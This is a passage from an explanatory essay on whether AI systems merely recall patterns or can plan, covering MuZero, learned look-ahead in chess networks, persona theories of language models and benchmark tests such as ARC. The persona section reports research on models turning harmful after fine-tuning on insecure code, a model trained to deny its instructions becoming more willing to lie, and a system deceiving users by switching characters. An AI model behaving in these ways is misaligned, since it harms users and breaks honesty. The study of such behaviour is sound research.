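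The source of the reward matters for the same reason. If human experts judge an agent's proposal before anyone tries it, the agent can't learn a strategy whose value the experts don't recognise. Silver and Sutton prefer rewards based on the consequences of the agent's actions. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a system for designing materials could learn from measurements of their strength. They also propose that the agent learn a model of its world, use it to plan, and correct it whenever its predictions fail.

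Choosing the right measurement is a serious difficulty for this plan. *Echo* (2026), a study of agents in everyday use, points out that an open environment has no automatic way to check whether an action achieved what the user wanted. A heart rate is easy to record, but it doesn't show whether the advice was good. Silver and Sutton propose letting users guide which measurements count towards the reward, so people would still help define success.

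Agents can also learn without rewards. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains agents on the situations that result from their own actions. This can teach an agent what its actions do, but information about which results are desirable has to come from another source.

### How much a simulator has to know

The journalist Timothy Lee raises a more basic objection in his newsletter, Understanding AI. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, he argues that an accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. A reader quotes him in the comments as calling data gathering "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". He develops the comparison with games in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Biology, wars and elections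 are much less predictable, and even very clever people have to run slow experiments to find out whether they are right.

Lee is right that a simulator can't supply facts nobody put into it, because of the limit on mutual information described earlier. If its designers don't know how a drug affects the liver, a billion simulated patients won't reveal it.

How much data a simulator needs depends on the system. Newton's law of gravitation and a few measurements are enough to simulate any number of planetary orbits, but nothing comparable exists for elections. Engineers can also compensate for some gaps in their knowledge by varying uncertain quantities in the simulator, such as the friction between a robot's fingers and an object, so that the robot learns a policy that works across the whole range. This helps much less when the simulator leaves out an entire mechanism.

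The objection mostly doesn't apply to mathematics and programming. A proof checker applies the actual rules of proof, and a program that runs on a test computer is a real program, so neither is an approximation. The tests may still be incomplete, and users may want something the tests don't measure. But models can practise on these tasks without anyone first collecting data about the physical world.

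Another of Lee's readers doubts that an AI with imperfect information can give another AI better knowledge by simulating the world for it, but thinks it could let the second AI practise acting in different situations and working out the consequences. A learner can get much better at using what a simulator contains, as AlphaZero did with the rules of chess. The learner may also learn the simulator's mistakes, and one reader warns that a system that behaves safely in a simulation may cause harm in the real world because of something the designers left out.

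For tasks that depend on unknown facts about the world, Silver and Sutton's proposal is consistent with much of Lee's point. Their agents would get the missing data by acting in the world, which is sometimes slow. A chess program can finish a game in seconds, but an agent testing a treatment for a chronic disease may have to wait months for the result. More computing power can help the agent choose better experiments and learn more from each one, but it can't shorten the time a treatment takes to work.

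## Look-ahead and imitated speakers inside the network

The simulators used to train models run outside the network. A network might also simulate something itself while computing an output, such as where a move leads or what a certain kind of person would write next.

### A learned model of the game

AlphaZero's search relies on a program that applies the rules of chess and returns the position each move leads to. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced that program with a learned one. Their system, MuZero, has three functions that it learns together:

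s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t)

(r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k)

(p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)

The first, h, turns what MuZero has observed so far, such as a board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Given a hidden state and a possible action, g predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. As in AlphaZero, f predicts move probabilities and a value. The search can apply g repeatedly to follow a sequence of actions that MuZero has not taken in the game.

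Suppose that in Ms. Pac-Man, g predicts 10 points for turning left and none for turning right, and f predicts 40 further points from the state after turning left and 60 from the state after turning right. If later points count nine tenths as much as immediate ones, left is worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 and right is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. The real search extends further ahead, using 50 simulations per search in Atari games and 800 in board games.

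MuZero's training penalises only wrong predictions of rewards, values and the search's move probabilities. Its hidden state does not have to match the real board, or even contain enough information to reconstruct it. MuZero might therefore lack a world model by the definition that *MetaOthello* reports, even though it plans with its model.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi without being given the rules, and did slightly better at Go. It also beat the previous best learning system on 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, its learned model still worked well in searches of 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, running more than about 100 simulations did not improve play further, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

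MuZero uses both kinds of simulation, practising in a game that programmers wrote and planning with a model it learned. But engineers wrote the search procedure, so MuZero does not show that a network can learn to look ahead by itself. Schrittwieser and colleagues did find that the Atari network still chose good moves with a single simulation, and suggested that it had absorbed the benefits of search. It could have done this by learning either good rules of thumb or how to look ahead internally.

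### Chess in a single pass

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without any search program. They took 10 million games between people on Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion examples, which they used to train a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one it rates highest.

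It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suspect that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents are hard to compare. They also tested several systems on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right:

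| System | Network that proposes moves | Network that estimates values | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 95.4% | – |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | – | – | 99.8% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the transformer's training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers. Among smaller networks with the same number of parameters, one with 16 layers solved 81.3 per cent of puzzles and one with two layers solved 54.7 per cent, though 32 layers were no better than 16. Extra layers might help because the network uses them to look ahead step by step, but they can also let it combine features into more complicated rules of thumb.

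Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large transformers can approximate algorithms and are not "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. The puzzle results rule out the possibility that the network only recalls stored positions, but they don't show which algorithm it approximates. In overwhelmingly winning positions, the network gave many moves a nearly 100 per cent chance of winning, so it could switch from one winning plan to another without ever finishing the game, which a player following a plan would not do. To work around this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network rated all of them above 99 per cent, so a little of the playing strength comes from Stockfish.

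### Future moves inside a chess network

To find out whether such a network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its internal values. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studying the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves. This part is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It is rated above 2600 on Lichess without search.

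In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move looks like a blunder to anyone who has not considered the rook move. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move, and the choice should depend on that representation.

The researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the internal values for one square at one layer from the run on the changed board into the run on the original. Then they measured how far the odds of the right move fell. They repeated this for every square and layer, on about 22,500 puzzles.

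In layer 10, the square where the third move ends (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Copying its values lowered the logarithm of the odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, lowered it by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

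One attention head in a later layer also often moved information from the third move's square to the first move's square, the direction that look-ahead requires. Setting that one attention weight, out of about 1.5 million, to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could identify the third move from Leela's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.

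This is good evidence that Leela's choice sometimes depends on a move it has not yet made. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also traced only one line of play, whereas a search compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies strongly with the position.

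### Right moves that the network drops

Look-ahead does not always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output step to the network's internal values after each layer, which shows the move it would choose if the remaining layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer, but a later layer replaced it.

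They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the tests for look-ahead. The future moves were still represented inside the network and still affected the probability of the right move. But 87.3 per cent of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. In 97.0 per cent of cases, Leela's estimate of the result was better after the right move than after the one it chose.

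The late layers tended to favour safe play, which is sensible in most games because giving away a piece is usually a mistake. When the researchers pushed the internal values away from that preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. So the same network contains an algorithm and a heuristic that can override it. The usual test of the narrow reading is whether a network fails on unusual cases, and that test would miss the algorithm in these positions.

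### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning. The agent is a recurrent network that does three rounds of internal computation before each move. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate model of the game and no search procedure.

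The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Such an agent might represent, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, so the researchers looked for both. Small linear probes predicted both far better from the network's values than from the board itself. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

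The routes developed over several rounds of computation, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some examples, a longer route replaced an obvious but blocked one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves at the start, its plans became more accurate. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time around when its plans became readable.

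Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans cause the moves by building levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. The agent normally takes the short one. They changed its internal values to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with an arrow. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route. "Random" means they added arbitrary values of similar size.

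| Layer | Agent's own route | Same, random | Route of a box | Same, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect on the agent's later moves is the strongest evidence that these are plans. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples. This network's internal layout also matches the grid of the game, which probably makes planning easier to learn and to detect. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in any environment.

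Even so, the Sokoban agent is a problem for the two-part description. It trained entirely by trying out actions in a simulated environment, yet it learned a way to find new strategies for levels it had not seen.

### Predicting text by modelling its author

A language model's data come from people, so predicting text may involve a different kind of internal simulation. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model can infer the beliefs, goals and other properties of a text's likely writer and use them to predict what comes next. Like Bender, Gebru and colleagues, he starts from the fact that the model has access only to text, not to the writer's mind, but he doesn't think this prevents it from representing the writer's intentions.

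Researchers call such a modelled speaker a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the hidden characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because persona and situation together predict the behaviour. If z stands for the possible speakers, an ideal predictor computes

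P(next | text) = Σ_z P(next | text, z) P(z | text).

Suppose a text asks whether 0.999…, with endless nines, equals 1, which it does. The answer is equally likely to come from a teacher, who would write "yes" 95 per cent of the time, or from a beginner, who would do so 30 per cent of the time. A good predictor gives "yes" a probability of 62.5 per cent. If the answer opens with a phrase that teachers use eight times as often as beginners, the probability of a teacher rises to 8/9 and that of "yes" to 88 per cent. The remaining 12 per cent comes from the mistakes that teachers and beginners make, which a good predictor of people has to predict too. A wrong answer from a model trained only on prediction therefore does not prove that it cannot compute the right one.

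*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the simulator (the model plus the procedure for sampling tokens) from the simulacra (the characters it produces). On this view a chatbot has no beliefs or goals of its own, though it can play a character that appears to have them, and "it is role-play all the way down". The paper adds that the distinction matters less once the role-play has real effects, for example if a chatbot that can send emails sends someone a threat while in character.

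This account is compatible with pattern-finding, since a persona is itself a regularity in text. If a model merely continued familiar phrases, as the parrot image suggests, training it on one narrow topic should mostly affect phrases connected with that topic. But if the model infers a speaker, that training should also change what it writes about other topics, because it provides evidence about the speaker.

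### Insecure code and a change of character

Betley and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that they took well-behaved language models and trained them further on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

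*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains this by considering what sort of character would give such an answer. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters. Post-training, the later stage in which developers turn the model into a chatbot, then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

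Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could have a large effect. In this made-up case, the model starts out with three hypotheses about the Assistant and sees two answers with security flaws that nobody asked for:

| The Assistant is | Probability at the start | Chance of writing such a flaw | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 98% | 1% | 55% | 3% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 17% | 26% |
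| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 28% | 71% |

A malicious character would also give harmful advice about other things, so the change spreads. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters might write it equally often, and their probabilities would stay the same. This matches the result for educational code. That result is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that flawed code itself is associated with hostile text, because similar code has different effects in different contexts.

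Marks and colleagues collect similar cases. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Another was trained on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing this.

Some evidence also comes from inside the network. Marks and colleagues describe a study of GPT-4o after harmful fine-tuning, in which researchers found a feature they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the bad behaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the fine-tuning seems to have used an existing representation of bad characters.

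*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares a model's internal values when it plays many characters. In several models, the main direction in which these values vary separates the default Assistant from the other characters. Marks and colleagues report that the same direction exists before post-training, when it represents helpful, professional people. They caution that researchers may find it easier to recognise representations a model keeps from pretraining than those it learns later.

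The persona account matters for how developers choose training examples. Marks and colleagues expect that a chatbot trained to deny knowing its instructions, rather than to truthfully decline to reveal them, will become more willing to lie in general. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises the concern that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values its developers did not intend.

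The theory is harder to test when a model behaves strangely. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed in its reasoning that it does, answered that the equation was incorrect, and then corrected itself. People seldom do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a consistent character and failed, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if human-like answers support the theory and other answers count as failed portrayals, few answers could contradict it. The theory's predictions about fine-tuning are better tests, because researchers can state them before training.

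### After reinforcement learning

Training a model to predict text and training it by reward can favour different answers. If the likely author of a text would get a sum wrong, a model that confidently predicts the right answer has a higher loss. Training by reward with an answer key favours the right answer whoever might have written the text. Enough training by reward could produce behaviour that does not resemble any speaker in the data. AlphaZero is the extreme case, since it plays to win without having learned from any human player.

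How far language models have moved in that direction depends partly on how much reinforcement learning adds to them. Marks and colleagues expect the persona account to hold better when it adds less. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but also another in which small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

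Post-trained models already differ from pure predictors, whose prediction of a coin toss should not depend on what a character in the text would like. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user tosses a coin to decide what to ask it. Heads leads to an easy probability problem, and tails to a request to help poison a city's water. When the text stopped just before the result, the model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas before post-training the model usually gave each side about half.

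*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) also reports that post-trained models can recognise when they are producing text themselves, while base models cannot. It interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. Such a special status for one character does not fit well with a simulator that treats all its characters alike. Marks and colleagues can still explain the coin result within their account if the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. They also consider that the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

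Reward might also shape how a model chooses between characters. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers reward it for being knowledgeable but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, so examining them one at a time would not reveal that the system as a whole deceives the user.

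Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the account did not seem to them to have become less useful during 2025, even though developers had greatly expanded post-training. They had not measured this. They think the account could become less accurate if developers train models for work that hardly any speaker in the data has done, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories directly. But each generation of chatbots leaves behind text about how chatbots behave, which gives later models a more detailed character to imitate.

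## Behavioural tests on altered and unfamiliar problems

A model that only imitated the writers in its training data would do worst on problems that those writers seldom posed, so behavioural tests use altered versions of familiar problems. Some change only surface details, such as the names and numbers, in a problem the model can solve. Others keep the general procedure but change a convention, for example by writing numbers in base 9. A model that has learned the general procedure should handle both changes, as long as it understands the new convention.

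### Base 9 and rare ciphers

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on eleven tasks, each in a familiar and an altered version. One alteration was to do addition in a different base, such as base 9, where each place is worth nine times the place to its right. To add 47 and 25 in base 9, we start with 7 + 5, which is one nine and three left over. We write 3, carry 1 and get 73, whereas the answer in base 10 is 72. In other altered tasks, a programming language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, or the knights and bishops were swapped at the start of a chess game.

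Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but much less accurately in base 9. They also asked it simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and it mostly got these right, so it had not just misunderstood the convention. It added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. On most of the altered tasks in the study, it still did better than guessing. They concluded that the model had some general ability but also depended on procedures specific to the familiar versions.

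A procedure that works only for one kind of problem can still be an algorithm rather than a table of stored answers. Some language models, for example, seem to add by rotating around a circle of period 10. That method is an algorithm, but it would get the last digit wrong in base 9.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) varied how likely the correct answer was instead of changing the convention. One task used a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. GPT-4 also did much better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with a shift of two.

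McCoy and colleagues explain this by the model's training to predict text. A predictor that is unsure of its decoding should weigh it against how common each reading is:

P(answer | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | answer) P(answer).

If the decoding favours the right word over a wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong word is 100 times as common in such a sentence, the wrong word ends up 5 times as likely as the right one. If the decoding favoured the right word by 10,000 to 1, the right word would be 100 times as likely as the wrong one. On this account, better decoding should shrink the effect without removing it. The same team's 2024 study of OpenAI's o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, fits that prediction. On the cipher task, o1 was right 92 per cent of the time for the likeliest messages and 47 per cent for the least likely. Its largest gains were on rare versions of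 common tasks, where GPT-4 had been weakest.

In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) make a stronger claim from similar evidence. They cite a finding that models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that occur often in their training data, and infer that the models only reproduce memorised sequences. The correlation isn't enough to support that inference, because a partly learned rule would also produce it. People, too, are quicker and more accurate with sums they have practised. Ben Slama and Armetta's own experiment counts against a fixed limit on models' ability to carry out such procedures. They trained a model with three billion parameters on the separate steps of long multiplication, such as multiplying two digits and adding the carry, and report that this significantly improved its ability to carry out the whole procedure.

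### Smaller kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of school word problems that developers have long used to test language models, so its questions and answers are widely available online. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, and each model's score varied between sets of versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. But the average score of GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, barely fell.

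A second change, adding irrelevant remarks to the problems, lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, which makes 190. The researchers added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

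Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data. Nearly every number in a schoolbook problem is meant to be used, so a model that had learned to use every number would subtract the five. But a pupil might do the same, for the same reason or because they assumed that Oliver throws small kiwis away. The result shows that these models had picked up a shortcut, but not that they had learned nothing else, since they solved the problem without the remark, using numbers they had probably never seen in that combination.

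### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made the puzzle larger. It tested models that write out long reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The models managed small stacks and failed completely at around ten disks. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

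*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is the best-known reply. Alex Lawsen wrote it, naming the model Claude Opus as his co-author, and later said that he had meant it partly as a joke. Its main objections were that the researchers had required the full list of moves, which for large stacks is longer than the models can output, and that some of their river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat for three, but the researchers had counted every such failure against the models.

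The second objection is correct, but the first explains only part of the result. At ten tokens a move, thirteen disks would take about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000, but ten disks would take only about 10,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models allowed to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time still ran into trouble at around eight disks. The models succeeded on solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs.

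Even if a system has the right rule, a small error rate per move can make its accuracy collapse as the puzzle gets longer. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi is right with probability 0.999, the chance of getting every move right is 88 per cent for seven disks, 36 per cent for ten and practically zero for fifteen. A person writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks would probably slip too. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by splitting up the work. Each call to a small model received the strategy and the current position and produced one move, and the system chose every move by a vote among several calls. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The whole system achieved this, using a strategy that people supplied, but the result shows that language models can carry out a long procedure.

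### Intelligence as learning efficiently

All these tests start from a familiar task. François Chollet, a machine learning researcher, wanted a test in which every task is new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task tells us little about intelligence, because engineers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, a system earns credit on each task in proportion to

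difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience).

If one program needs ten million games to reach a certain level and another needs ten, the second is far more intelligent by this measure, even though they play equally well.

His test, ARC, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and counting, not language or factual knowledge.

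In 2024 Chollet drew a conclusion close to the two-part description. According to The Decoder's *1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, he said systems like GPT-4o memorise millions of patterns and apply them to new inputs, which works "until you introduce any amount of novelty". Test scores at the time were consistent with his view. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that models' scores had risen from 0 per cent in 2020 to 5 per cent in 2024.

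The foundation has made the test harder twice. ARC-AGI-2 has more difficult grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize (2026) reported that at launch humans scored 100 per cent and the best AI scored 0.26 per cent. The table shows how the scores have changed.

| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
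|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | About $200 a task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | 87.5% | About $20,000 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a program that refines its answers | 54% | $30 a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |
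| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model | 0.26% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% | – |

The o3 costs are estimates from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the GPT-6.2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an average human score of 60 per cent on the grid puzzles, though it isn't clear which set of puzzles this covers. In the post's cost comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent at $1.90 a task, while the foundation had paid its human participants $5 a task plus a fee for turning up.

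Chollet's remark doesn't hold for language models in general, though it may have been right about GPT-4o. The models that now solve these puzzles also learned from text and reward. The main difference is that they learned, through reinforcement learning, to reason at length before answering.

### Notes, memory and unfamiliar games

The score of 99.9 per cent depends on how the testers connected GPT-6 Astra to the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two set-ups. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the provider adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, at a cost of $26,098.

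The gap is similar for other models. In the 4 December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest standard score, 81.2 per cent. In July, OpenAI tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by switching on the same two functions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With them on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

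Whether this is fair depends on what the extra software contributes. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings available to every customer but not software that contains knowledge about the test. That seems reasonable. The adapter gives the model a memory of its own earlier thinking and no information about any game.

GPT-6 Astra also learned the games quickly. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels than the median for people who completed the level. Its notes recorded the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the steps it planned, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote separate programs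 to find routes, handle combat, model the patrols and check its predictions against what happened.

The model wrote its own simulator of the maze from a few observations, rather than being given one by an engineer, and then used it to plan. The two-part description doesn't cover this sense of "simulating strategies".

Systems built on weaker models can do something similar. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. Some models that are good at grid puzzles do badly on these games without such help. ARC Prize lists Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so a model that can infer a rule from examples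 can't necessarily find one by exploring.

The foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The games are small, their rules involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. The foundation's next test, planned for early 2027, will require inventing new ideas.

### Easy questions, sixteen times

The same models sometimes get very easy questions wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 such questions at Google. For one, the model is shown a picture of steaming coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants with different names, order or layout. A model answers every question six times, without tools.

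The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if asked each of the four questions in a family four times. The five averaged 86 per cent on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92 per cent.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would pass only 61 per cent of families, because 0.97¹⁶ is 0.61. The best models do better than that because their errors cluster on a few questions. But the errors don't cluster by kind of task, since a model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely to fail the other three. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together had only 11. A model that lacked the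 rule for such tasks would fail the whole family, so something in that variant's picture or wording must be causing the errors in models from different companies.

Errors of visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 98 per cent of the families of text questions about arithmetic, sorting and following rules. The questions within each family have different names and details but the same logic, a design close to that of GSM-Symbolic. Such changes hardly affect the performance of the best current models.

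Extra reasoning also helps much less with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks. A possible explanation is that the model reasons correctly about scenes it has misread.

Other tests of vision gave similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 questions. For 16 per cent of the questions, and 62 per cent of those about counting, every model failed all three attempts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures by 24 models on intuitive visual tasks. It attributed 53 per cent to errors in perception, 41 per cent to missing something that the picture only implied, and 5 per cent to errors in abstract reasoning.

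The narrow reading does fit some of the errors. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking the changed detail, or accepted a false premise. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, however, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed.

### People fail too

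We should compare such failures with how people do before treating them as proof that a system cannot reason. In a classic puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. Griggs and Cox (1982) gave students a puzzle of this type and one with the same logic about checking whether people drinking beer are over the legal age. Nearly three quarters solved the beer version, and none solved the abstract one. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found that language models also reason better about believable content.

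The logic of the tests with altered problems implies that these students relied on familiar patterns. They probably did, but nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Failing an unfamiliar version of a problem shows that the ability is not fully general, or that something interfered with using it.

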